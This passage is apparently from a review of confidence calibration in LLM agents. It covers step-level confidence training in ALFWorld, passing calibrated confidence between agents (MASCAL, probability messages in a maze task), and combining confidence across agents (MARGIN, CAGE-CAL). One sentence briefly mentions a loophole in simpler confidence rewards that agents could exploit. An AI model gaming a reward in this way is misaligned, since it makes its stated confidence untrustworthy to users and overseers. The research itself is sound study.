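The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B to search a local copy of Wikipedia. Compared with the baselines, ten-bin ECE fell by up to 68 percent and AUROC rose by up to 17 percent, both in relative terms. Accuracy stayed competitive with that of agents rewarded only for correct answers. The comparison with temperature scaling is weak because the researchers fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to labelled answers. The rise in AUROC is more convincing because no choice of temperature could have produced it.

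This training scores confidence in a final answer. Hathidara extended the idea to every step of a run by rewarding the agent's stated chance of success according to the eventual outcome. In each round of training, the agent, a 2024 model called Qwen2.5-7B, attempted four ALFWorld tasks six times each. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards, and a control that earned a reward only for stating confidence in the right format.

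| | Untrained | Format only | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, all steps | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.082–0.163 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| ECE, first three steps | 0.277 | 0.290 | 0.051–0.133 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| AUROC within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

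Much of the drop in ECE comes from learning the base rate, which is the share of steps that belong to successful attempts. The untrained agent's base rate was only 5.7 percent, although 20.1 percent of its attempts succeeded, because failed attempts last longer. An agent that stated 0.057 at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054. The trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054 and base rates between 0.046 and 0.057, so they did little or no better than if they had stated their base rate at every step.

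Learning the success rate across all steps can make early forecasts worse. The two versions with the lowest overall ECE, 0.053 and 0.054, had the highest ECE in the first three steps, 0.133 and 0.116. Their forecasts for those steps averaged about 0.1, but about 0.2 of the steps belonged to successful attempts. A user deciding whether to let a run continue would need the ECE for the early steps.

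Part of the overconfidence that remained in one version came from its reward, which included a small bonus for avoiding extreme values. For a step with probability *p* of eventual success, the part of the expected reward that depends on the stated confidence *c* is

$$-(c-p)^2 + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$$

The expected reward is highest at *c* = (*p* + 0.2)/1.4. At a base rate of 0.057, the best confidence to state is therefore 0.18. The agent trained with this reward stated 0.161 on average.

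### Recognizing hard tasks and failing attempts

The AUROC for early steps rose from 0.689 to 0.790 in the best version. This improvement can't come from the base rate, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It doesn't come from step position either, since ranking the first three steps by number gives an AUROC of 0.50. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 56 to 66 percent belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49 percent before training.

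An agent can achieve a high AUROC without judging how well an attempt is going. Suppose it always succeeds at an easy task and always fails at a hard one. If it states a confidence of 0.6 throughout the first and 0.1 throughout the second, its AUROC is 1, even though its confidence depends only on the task. To separate judging tasks from judging attempts, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. This within-task AUROC was no higher than the untrained agent's, but only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training, so the comparison could have missed a small gain.

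The improvement already appears at the agent's first action, when every attempt at a task has the same starting information. AUROC at that step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while the within-task AUROC stayed near chance. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of every task when it always chose its most likely output. Training changed this partly because all six attempts at a task often ended the same way. When all six failed, the reward favoured lower confidence at every step, including the first, but the agent had no successful attempt to compare them with and so couldn't learn from them what distinguishes a good attempt.

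The trained agent can therefore warn a user earlier that a task is too hard, but it can't reliably identify which attempts to stop. Training also helps little with choosing tasks. Among the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, 35 to 36 percent of attempts succeeded after training, compared with 36 percent before. The untrained agent already ranked tasks well once it had some feedback from the environment.

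In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training raised within-task AUROC over the first three steps by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a paired comparison. But the trained agent's overall figure was only 0.506, below the format-only control's 0.517. Hathidara does not attribute the gain to the confidence reward.

### Which figures can be compared

| Study | What confidence refers to | What counts as one case | Main measure |
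|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | success of a coding run | a run at one point in time | ECE, signed gap |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | success of a finished run | a run | AUROC, ECE |
| Xuan and colleagues, tool comparison | the final answer | a wrong answer | mean confidence |
| Xuan and colleagues, training | the final answer | an answer | ECE, ten bins |
| Mavi and colleagues | a step or a whole response | a step or a response | AUROC |
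| *Agentic Confidence Calibration* | success of a finished run | a run | ECE, AUROC |
| Hathidara | success of the whole attempt | a step | ECE, ten equal-width bins |

Comparisons of ECE are safest within a single study, such as those between Claude's reviews with and without the search for bugs, or between Hathidara's trained agents and the format-only control. Differences in ECE between studies may reflect how hard the tasks were more than how well the agents judged themselves.

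Hathidara's ECE over all steps is closest to TC-ECE. The untrained agent's 0.419 can be compared with the 0.209 and 0.650 that Lin and colleagues found in ALFWorld, but the models, prompts and success rates differ. Hathidara's trained agents should not be ranked against the coding agents on ECE, because an agent can get a low ECE in ALFWorld just by expecting failure at nearly every step, whereas each coding task counts once at each point where the researchers asked for an estimate.

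## The argument for passing confidence from one agent to the next

So far, the reader of an agent's confidence has been a user or a researcher. When agents work in sequence, the first reader is another agent. If one agent answers "the Seine" to the question about Marie Curie's birthplace, the agent drafting her biography has to do something with that answer before any person sees it. The argument for attaching a confidence value has five premises:

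1. The downstream agent can choose whether to rely on the answer, check it or redo the work.
2. Upstream answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
3. The text of the message does not show well enough which they are.
4. A calibrated probability does.
5. The downstream agent will take the probability into account.

If all five premises hold, passing confidence should improve the final answers. Each premise needs its own evidence, because even an accurate confidence number won't help a receiving agent that ignores it, or one that has nothing to decide because it can't check what it receives.

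### Whether there is anything to decide

Whether the first premise holds depends on whether developers give the receiver a search tool and the budget to use it. The receiver's choice also has to affect the result. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) sent the least confident 20 percent of a search system's answers back for another round of retrieval. Accuracy rose by 0.74 percentage points, a net gain of only about 4 correct answers per 100 rechecked. Rechecking a random 20 percent lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. Confidence helped pick out the doubtful answers, but a second attempt by the same agents rarely fixed them.

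The second premise is easy to confirm. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, by having it answer five sets of questions and pass its answers on. It was wrong on 13 percent of 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and on 61 percent of BIRD, where the task is to write database queries. Better upstream models make fewer errors, but when the researchers compared four on two of the sets, none was right more than 85 percent of the time.

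### What the receiver can tell from the message

Gong and colleagues also tested how well receivers cope with wrong messages. Each receiver had the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages or the database description. It first answered every question three times without a message, and a question counted as solvable if at least two of these answers were right. After the receivers saw the upstream answer, 297 of 2,667 solvable questions (11.1 percent) went from right to wrong across five receivers and five question sets. In the worst combination of receiver and question set, 32 percent of solvable questions did.

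The receivers were mostly copying. In 77 of the 82 such cases that the researchers examined, the new answer was the specific wrong answer in the message. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, and telling the receiver to prioritize its own evidence didn't help. In a sample of written reasoning, receivers cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer.

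Correct messages helped receivers about as much as wrong ones hurt them. For receivers with their own evidence, seeing the message changed accuracy by −0.6 points on average, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3. A signal that separated correct messages from wrong ones could therefore improve accuracy a good deal.

This only partly supports the third premise. The receivers had enough evidence to notice the errors but didn't use it properly. This is a problem for the argument, because an agent that follows a wrong answer despite its own evidence might also follow it despite a low confidence value.

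A better reason to think that text is insufficient is that many handoffs contain very little of it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent undecided between two searches can send the same query as an agent confident in one. They call this confidence laundering, because the uncertain decision looks like any other valid one to the receiver. This is plainly true of a message that contains only "the Seine", but less true of a full report, because the receiver can judge the sources it quotes.

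How a receiver should act on a confidence value depends on what it loses by ignoring a good message. Suppose that discarding the message raises accuracy by *g* when the upstream answer is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the answer is right. With a calibrated confidence *c*, discarding helps on average when

$$(1-c)\,g > c\,l, \quad \text{that is, when } c < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

On BIRD, Gong and colleagues found a gain of 10.9 points and a loss of about 21, so the receiver should discard a message only if its confidence is below 0.34. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss about 25, which lowers the threshold to 0.06. The researchers also express these thresholds as the precision an error detector would need, which is 66 percent on BIRD and 94 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA. In both cases, a message with a 50 percent chance of being right is still worth using, and a receiver that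 discarded such messages and started again would do worse than one that was given no confidence scores.

### Sending probabilities instead of actions

The fourth premise has some theory behind it. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compare two agents who send each other their preferred action with two who send the probability that an action is correct. Their model task has a chain of hidden signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In an example with three signs, Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, Bob sees *b*₂, and the probability that action 1 is correct (otherwise action 0 is) equals

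$$p^* = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Suppose *b*₁ is +1, *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1. Alice, who speaks first, knows only the first term. The others depend on Bob's sign and average to zero, so she sends 0.70. Bob infers from this that *b*₁ is +1, subtracts 0.15 and sends 0.55. Alice then infers that *b*₂ is −1, subtracts 0.10 and gets 0.45. Action 0 is slightly better, which neither agent could have known alone.

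If they send only actions, Alice begins with action 1. Bob also prefers action 1, as he would whatever his sign was, because 0.15 can't outweigh 0.20. Alice therefore learns nothing from his reply and stays with action 1. Shi, Hussing and colleagues prove that for any number of signs, if the first weight is larger than the second, actions never convey more than the first sign, while exact probabilities add one sign in every round until the last speaker knows everything relevant.

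In the example, the agents that send actions end up with the worse action in a quarter of all cases. The loss is small because the probabilities in those cases are 0.45 and 0.55. Sending probabilities instead raises the chance of a correct action from 70 to 72.5 percent.

The theorem also requires the probabilities that agents exchange to carry a lot of information. Alice can recover Bob's sign from 0.55 because she knows the weights and every combination of signs leads to a different probability. The probability therefore encodes everything the agents have learned so far. With a long chain of signs, the agents would have to exchange more decimal places than language models usually state.

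Miscalibration can cause Alice to infer the wrong sign. Suppose Bob's sign is +1, so he should send 0.85, but he is underconfident and halves every distance from 0.5. He sends 0.675. Alice knows that only 0.55 and 0.85 are possible, so she picks the nearer one, 0.55, and gets the sign wrong. Halving the distances doesn't change the order of Bob's messages, so his AUROC would be unaffected. Alice could avoid the error if she knew about his habit and doubled the distance from 0.5 before decoding.

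Undoing it is recalibration, and Shi, Hussing and colleagues prove that in their task it can recover the exact probability. If the speaker is also drawn towards the number he has just heard, the recalibration map needs that earlier number as an input too. The property they aim for is stricter than ordinary calibration. For a forecast *p̂* that follows another agent's forecast *q̂*, it requires

$$\Pr(a^* = a \mid \hat{p}, \hat{q}) = \hat{p}(a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

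Here *a*\* is the correct action. Suppose a downstream agent always states 0.7, and is right 90 percent of the time when the upstream value is 0.9 and 50 percent of the time when it is 0.5. If both values are equally common, the agent is calibrated but fails this stricter test, called cross-calibration, because it ignores the information in the upstream value. Cross-calibration is therefore relevant to the fifth premise as well as the fourth.

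### Two agents in a maze

To test whether any of this applies to language models, Shi, Hussing and colleagues used a task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two agents must find their way through a maze, here a 6-by-6 grid, and each sees only half of the cells. They exchange messages for four rounds before every move, and a single wrong move ends the attempt.

Small transformers trained on the task behaved much as the theory predicts. Success rose from round to round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. When the researchers distorted the probabilities so that they no longer matched how often the moves were right, success collapsed. Recalibrating each agent's probabilities in isolation recovered much of the loss. When the researchers also pulled the probabilities towards the previous message, recalibration that took this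 message into account recovered nearly all of the loss.

General-purpose models gained much less from stating probabilities. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each. Stated probabilities did no better than actions for three of the four models and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Recalibrating the probabilities with a function fitted on 100 other mazes at least doubled every model's success rate after four rounds.

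Because errors compound over a run, a small improvement in accuracy per move can double the success rate. If errors are independent, going from 90 to 97 percent per move doubles it over the ten moves of the shortest possible path.

Part of the improvement also had little to do with uncertainty. The mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97 percent of the time. Shi, Hussing and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with even odds on down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as recalibration. Much of that model's gain therefore came from the base rates of the four moves. For GPT-5, recalibration did slightly better than the rule. The maze results are good evidence that raw stated probabilities can fail as messages, but they only weakly support the claim that corrected probabilities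 convey much about a particular maze.

### How MASCAL trains both sides

Fan and colleagues address the fourth and fifth premises together, with a method called MASCAL that trains one agent to produce a calibrated value and the next agent to use it. All their agents start from Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The upstream agent does its part of the task, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and ends with one of two reserved tokens, H for high confidence or L for low. The confidence comes from the raw scores *z* that the model computes for these two tokens:

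$$c = \sigma(z_H - z_L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

Equal scores give a *c* of 0.5, and a score for H that is 2 higher gives 0.88. Training can adjust *c* directly because *c* varies smoothly with the model's scores, unlike a number written out as text. The downstream agent receives a report with the sub-question, the answer, the supporting evidence and *c*.

Three training signals act on different parts of the output. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

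- A reward of *Y* shapes the work and the answer.
- A reward of 1 − (*Y* − *c*)² shapes only the written analysis.
- A loss of −*Y* log *c* − (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *c*), called the calibration loss, adjusts *c* itself.

Keeping these apart closes the loophole that Xuan and colleagues found in simpler rewards, because the confidence reward doesn't affect how the agent answers.

The researchers trained the upstream agent on half of the questions, froze it, and had it write reports on the other half. The downstream agent then trained on these reports with the same three signals and one addition, meant to make it use the value. For every token the downstream agent wrote, the researchers computed how much its log-probability changed when a marker saying "unavailable" replaced the upstream confidence. Calling that change Δₜ, they weighted the task signal at each token by

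$$w_t = 1 + 0.5\,(s_t - \bar{s}), \qquad s_t = \tanh|\Delta_t|$$

where *s̄* is the average of *s*ₜ over the run. If *s̄* is 0.1 and removing the confidence changes a token's log-probability by 1, that token gets a weight of 1.33. The agent thus learns more from the points where the upstream value influenced it, whether the attempt turned out well or badly. This added between 3 and 14 percent to the training time.

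### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Fan and colleagues tested three arrangements. In sequential handoff, a planner splits a question that needs several facts, the upstream agent answers the first part with one search, and the downstream agent can use two more searches to answer the whole question. In report fusion, two upstream agents answer the first part independently. In answer review, the upstream agent solves a whole logic or mathematics problem and the downstream agent keeps or revises the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three test sets for each arrangement.

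| System | Handoff | Fusion | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained on the task | 50.47 | 50.47 | 72.77 |
| One agent, calibration training added | 52.97 | 52.97 | 73.11 |
| Several agents, trained on the task | 47.49 | 54.78 | 72.91 |
| Calibration training added | 53.28 | 56.23 | 76.01 |
| Confidence passed on | 55.45 | 57.26 | 78.32 |
| Weighting added (full MASCAL) | 59.00 | 61.45 | 78.69 |

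On sequential handoff, two trained agents that passed no confidence did worse than one trained agent working alone (47.49 against 50.47 percent). With MASCAL, the pair reached 59.00 percent. But half of the pair's 11.5-point improvement came from calibration training, before the agents passed any confidence values. Passing the values added 2.2 points, and training the receiver to attend to them added 3.6. A fair estimate of the receiver's gain from the signal is therefore 5.7 points. It is unclear why calibration training alone raised accuracy so much, and its effect was much smaller in report fusion.

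Accuracy on logic problems was 73.85 percent without confidence and 73.92 percent with calibrated confidence passed on. Only the weighting raised it noticeably, to 76.59 percent. The fifth premise therefore can't be assumed, even for a receiver trained on reports containing the value. Receivers without such training may disregard the value. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) found that commercial models from 2025 largely discounted a stance and a confidence value that arrived without reasons, though it studied opinions rather than accuracy.

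The gain from handoff also varied across test sets. On MuSiQue, whose training questions the agents had learned from, MASCAL scored only 2 points higher than the single trained agent (49.31 against 47.26 percent). On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 15 points higher. Even the untrained pair nearly matched the single trained agent there, so those questions may simply suit a division of labour.

Two earlier methods that pass confidence between agents, ConfMAD and DMAD, reached 46.78 and 49.79 percent on handoff, below the single trained agent. Both were built for debates in which all agents answer the same question, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. It does show that attaching some confidence value to a message isn't enough.

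Passing confidence also improved the downstream agent's own confidence estimates, sometimes more clearly than its accuracy. In report fusion, it raised accuracy by 1 point but cut the Brier score of the final answer from 0.302 to 0.197. An agent that builds on an earlier result needs to know how doubtful that result is to judge its own answer, even when it cannot correct the earlier result. When the full system answered only the 20 percent of questions it was most confident about, it was right 86 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the task.

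### Taking the value away

Fan and colleagues tested whether the receiver used the upstream value by hiding it from a fully trained system or replacing it with a random number between 0 and 1.

| Upstream confidence | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.00 | 61.45 | 76.59 | 78.69 |
| Hidden | 50.00 | 54.98 | 76.28 | 77.42 |
| Random | 49.32 | 54.80 | 73.86 | 73.07 |

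The receiver clearly depended on the value. It also searched more often when the upstream confidence was low, and in answer review it was more likely to revise the answer. But the 9-point drop on handoff when the value was hidden overstates how much passing confidence helps, because MASCAL had been trained to rely on it. Agents that had calibration training but never passed confidence scored 53.28 percent, 3 points more than MASCAL with the value hidden. About a third of the drop therefore came from removing an input that MASCAL expected.

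The results on the review tasks are evidence against the third premise. Hiding the confidence value lowered the score by about 1 point in mathematics and 0.3 in logic, which suggests that the downstream agent could judge a worked solution almost as well from its text. Random values lowered the mathematics score by over 5 points, so a confidence value can mislead an agent even when the agent can already judge the work and gains little from the value.

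Fan and colleagues also conclude from another test that an uncalibrated signal can be worse than none. Without the calibration loss, accuracy on report fusion fell to 51.81 percent, below the 54.78 percent of the system that passed no confidence. However, they describe these tests as removing a component from the downstream agent's training. If the upstream agents kept the loss in their own training, the values they passed on were as well calibrated as before, and the result reflects how the downstream agent learned to use them. In the other three settings, the version without the loss still beat the system that passed no confidence. The result with random values is better evidence that bad confidence values do harm.

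### Longer chains

The same agents had trained only on questions with a single handoff, but they also worked on MuSiQue questions that need three or four facts, with two and three handoffs.

| | Accuracy, 3 facts | Brier score | Accuracy, 4 facts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, no confidence passed | 32.39 | 0.521 | 17.21 | 0.674 |
| MASCAL without weighting | 34.51 | 0.191 | 19.65 | 0.176 |
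| MASCAL | 37.85 | 0.190 | 20.19 | 0.174 |

MASCAL kept its lead in accuracy, but the lead shrank from 5.5 points to 3. Fan and colleagues take the stable Brier score as a sign that calibration carried over to longer chains, but the base rate suggests that it didn't for the longest, the four-fact questions. An agent that stated a confidence of 0.20 for every four-fact question would have a Brier score of about 0.161, better than MASCAL's 0.174. MASCAL's AUROC of 0.76 means that its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, so by Murphy's decomposition its reliability term must be more than 0.174 − 0.161 = 0.013. That corresponds to a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy of at least 0.11. The agents were probably overconfident, since they had trained on questions they got right far more often.

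This calculation is necessary because the paper reports Brier scores and AUROC but not ECE or a signed gap. For the upstream agent's answers on MuSiQue, the Brier score was 0.097 and the AUROC 0.87, compared with 0.158 and 0.79 for training on the task alone. The confidence signal improved, but these scores don't show how much of the improvement was in calibration and how much in discrimination.

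### Does the value have to be calibrated?

The MASCAL experiments don't settle whether calibration matters to the downstream agent. That agent trained on thousands of reports from one frozen upstream agent, so it could have learned to read any consistent scale. If the upstream agent had always sent the square of its true confidence, the downstream agent could have learned that 0.64 means 0.8. A simple test would be to train the downstream agent on such a distorted scale. If accuracy stayed the same, it would be enough for the value to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

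Calibration should matter most when the receiver hasn't trained with the sender, as Bob's misread message shows. But Fan and colleagues started all their agents from the same base model, gave them fixed roles, and left teams of different models to future work. The maze experiments did use receivers that had not trained with their partners, but both agents in each pair were the same model, and the base rates of the moves explain part of the gain from recalibration. These studies therefore don't test different models that haven't trained together, where the argument for calibration is strongest.

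### Checking the work or passing better evidence

For mathematics and logic, checking for errors seems a better use of a developer's effort than passing confidence, since the receiver did almost as well without the confidence value. Gong and colleagues found that telling receivers where the upstream agent had gone wrong helped more than a general warning, while pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all. But they already knew where the errors were, and a working system would first have to find them.

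A receiver that has seen the draft also checks it less independently than it seems. Having the receiver answer before reading the message didn't protect it from wrong answers. Using a different model worked better. When the upstream answer was wrong, removing the message raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points, and giving the task to another receiver raised it by a further 11 to 24. But removing a correct message lowered accuracy by over 20 points, so someone still has to decide which answers to withhold, and a confidence value is one way to decide.

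A message with a wrong answer can still be useful if it contains better evidence. On one set of questions with kimi-k2.6 as the upstream model, Gong and colleagues found that wrong messages lowered the receiver's accuracy by 23 points on the 18 questions it could solve alone, but raised it by 19 points on the 69 it couldn't. When a wrong message helped, its reasoning usually contained the right answer. Low confidence in the final answer would have been accurate in these cases, but a receiver that discarded messages for low confidence would have lost the help.

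In the maze, the agents would have done best to send each other their halves of the map, which are only 18 cells each. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent of the mazes when it saw the whole map, far more than any pair achieved. Longer messages don't necessarily convey that evidence, and success was close to zero when Shi, Hussing and colleagues had the agents pass on their full responses. Their case for probabilities applies where the evidence is too large to send or the receiver can't read it, as with robots that have different sensors. The maze only simulates this restriction, since its agents could have sent their halves of the map.

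A single number also leaves out the reason for the doubt. If the upstream agent doubts its answer about the river because it is unsure of Curie's birthplace, the biography writer should look up the birthplace, but a confidence score for the river doesn't identify that step. For this reason, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* argues for passing vectors taken from the sender's internal activations, which would require access to the internals of both models. A sentence naming the doubtful step needs no such access. The upstream agent in MASCAL already writes an analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, but the report it passes on includes the number and not the analysis.

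## Confidence from several agents on the same question

A developer can give several agents the same question and combine their answers, instead of passing one agent's result to the next. Suppose three agents are asked which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace. Two answer "the Vistula" and one answers "the Seine". A coordinator, which may be a program or another agent, can use the agents' confidence to choose one answer, weight their votes, or report a single probability that the group's answer is right.

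A coordinator choosing between two agents needs a confidence of 0.9 to mean the same thing from both. If it also has to report the probability that the group's answer is right, it needs to know how often the agents make the same mistakes. The group can use that probability to decide whether to involve a person. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues compute a lower bound on it from labelled debates similar to the current one. The group acts only if the bound exceeds a threshold the user sets, and otherwise sends the question to a person.

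### Three agents at 0.8

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each always states a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time, so all three are calibrated. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. If the agents always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is right only 80 percent of the time.

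| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a unanimous answer | 52% | 100% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of two-to-one majorities | 0.80 | none occur |
| Accuracy of the majority overall | 0.896 | 0.80 |

The stated confidence values are the same in both columns, so they can't determine the group's confidence, just as calibrated steps can't determine the confidence of a run. If the agents share one outcome on a random tenth of the questions and are independent on the rest, their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, but the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong rises from 1.5 to 4.8 percent.

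Many systems use the vote share, the fraction of agents that gave the winning answer, as the group's confidence. Suppose three agents are each right 80 percent of the time. If they always make identical errors, the vote share is always 1, which is 0.2 too high. If their errors are independent, the vote share for a two-to-one majority is 0.67, which is too low. The gap grows when there are more possible wrong answers, because two independent agents then rarely pick the same one. On questions with five options, an answer with two of three votes is right about 93 percent of the time if agents that err pick among the four wrong options at random.

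### Adjusting each model's confidence from its record

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, puts the confidence values of different models on a common scale by keeping a running record for each model:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into three equal bands.
2. For each model and band, keep one running average of accuracy and one of stated confidence. A new answer gets a weight of 4 percent, so each average mostly reflects the last 25 or so answers in that band.
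3. Divide the average accuracy by the average confidence, and multiply the model's next stated confidence by the result.
4. If a band has few answers, blend its ratio with the model's ratio over all bands.

If a model's stated confidence averages 0.90 and it is right 60 percent of the time, the ratio of accuracy to confidence is 0.67, so its next answer stated at 0.90 counts as 0.60. The correction builds up gradually because average confidence and accuracy in the top band both start at 0.83. After one wrong answer stated at 0.90, the next 0.90 still counts as 0.86.

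The coordinator then adds up the adjusted values for each answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. This isn't the best rule, even for calibrated agents. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, the best weight for an agent with confidence *c* is log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). Suppose one agent says yes with a confidence of 0.95 and two say no with 0.70 each. The weights sum to 2.94 for yes and 1.69 for no, and yes is right with probability 0.78. Adding the confidence values instead gives 0.95 for yes and 1.40 for no, so the coordinator picks the less likely answer.

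Armstrong tested MARGIN on programming tasks with 18 open models, including small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025). The models answered once, without taking actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents with longer runs. To see whether confidence identifies the better answer, Armstrong took every pair of answers to the same task in which exactly one was right, and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. As with AUROC, ties count as half, and random guessing would score 50 percent. The figures below are from the October 2026 version of the paper and differ from earlier versions.

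| Benchmark | Right answer had higher confidence: stated | Adjusted | Group's choice was right: stated | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.5% | 81.7% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| MBPP | 49.9% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| BigCodeBench, hard tasks | 42.4% | 63.4% | 15.1% | 27.9% |

Stated confidence was no better than chance on the two easier benchmarks and worse than chance on BigCodeBench. Models with lower pass rates on BigCodeBench tended to have higher average confidence, with a correlation of −0.69 between the two.

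The group's choices in the table depend on how the coordinator breaks ties. With stated confidence, the leading answers were tied on 60 to 79 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Two programs count as the same answer only if their text matches almost exactly, so the highest confidence from a single model probably often decided the vote. Models state round numbers, which makes ties more likely. The table assumes random tie-breaking, but Armstrong's main analysis used a fixed order of model names. With that order, the gains were 14.0 points on BigCodeBench, 4.3 on MBPP and only 0.8 on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain could be due to chance.

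Much of the improvement may come from learning which models are generally good, without information about the particular task. One of the methods Armstrong compared with MARGIN ignores stated confidence and uses each model's accuracy on its last 200 answers. That method's ECE was about the same as MARGIN's on HumanEval and MBPP, and almost 0.09 lower on BigCodeBench. The results also do not establish that the group does better than its strongest model alone.

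MARGIN did better when the tasks changed. Nine of the models switched to BigCodeBench after building a record on HumanEval, and their adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.130, compared with 0.153 for the best of five other updating methods and 0.668 for unadjusted confidence. But this requires finding out whether every model's answer was right. When the coordinator learned only the outcome for the model it trusted most, MARGIN's ECE rose to 0.465. Tests can supply the outcomes for programs, but if they finish before the coordinator has to choose, it can simply pick a program that passes.

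### Agreement between agents that talk to each other

MARGIN corrects each model separately, so it doesn't measure how often models fail together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, did so with groups of up to 20 agents. They combined four small open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) with five prompts each. The most common answer was the group's answer. The agents either answered independently or communicated in one of four patterns:

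- debate, in which every agent sees all the others' first answers and can revise its own;
- a chain, in which each agent sees the answers of those before it;
- a hub, in which one agent sees the answers of the others;
- a tree, in which answers pass upwards from pairs of agents.

On similar questions, whether one agent was right had a correlation of about 0.35 with whether another was, even when the agents answered independently and had different models and prompts. Some of this is presumably because some questions are easy or hard for every model. With that correlation, the three agents at 0.8 would be right about 89 percent of the time when they all agreed, instead of the 98.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. The chain raised the correlation by 0.18 and debate by 0.12. Sharing a prompt added only 0.01, so varying the prompts does little to make errors independent. Sharing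 a model added 0.10, but in the same analysis it explained none of the variation between pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of that size.

Huang and colleagues also report that communication often turns right answers into wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 32 percent of the agents that were right on their own were wrong in the chain. Most of this is probably ordinary variation between two attempts, because 23 percent also went from right to wrong in the hub pattern, where all agents but one answer without seeing the others' answers. This suggests that the chain itself accounts for roughly 9 percentage points. On GSM8K, 6 percent went from right to wrong in both patterns.

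Averaged over five benchmarks, the vote share had an ECE of 0.180 for independent agents, 0.195 for the chain and 0.146 for debate. When the vote share of independent agents is below the group's accuracy, communication can bring the two closer just by making agents agree more often. The lower ECE for debate therefore doesn't show that its agreement was better evidence of a correct answer.

### Comparing a group with its silent counterpart

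Huang and colleagues developed CAGE-CAL to correct the vote share upward or downward. For each question, it represents the group as a graph with one node per agent. The edges record whether one agent saw another's answer and how strongly their successes and failures correlated on the 20 most similar labelled questions. Further links join agents that share a model, a prompt or an answer.

CAGE-CAL builds a second graph from a run in which the same agents answered the same question without communicating. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers, and another network uses both lists and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the group's answer is right. In principle, this lets the method give lower confidence to agreement that arose through communication.

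The table gives ECE and AUROC averaged over the five patterns. The recalibrated vote share uses Kumar and colleagues' method, which fits a curve and then bins its outputs. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task.

| Benchmark | Vote share | Vote share, recalibrated | CAGE-CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.114, 0.82 | 0.096, 0.81 | 0.043, 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.252, 0.71 | 0.084, 0.71 | 0.065, 0.80 |
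| MMLU-Pro | 0.117, 0.62 | 0.078, 0.62 | 0.093, 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.180, 0.83 | 0.023, 0.83 | 0.016, 0.84 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.239, 0.66 | 0.069, 0.66 | 0.061, 0.90 |
| Average | 0.180, 0.73 | 0.070, 0.73 | 0.056, 0.84 |

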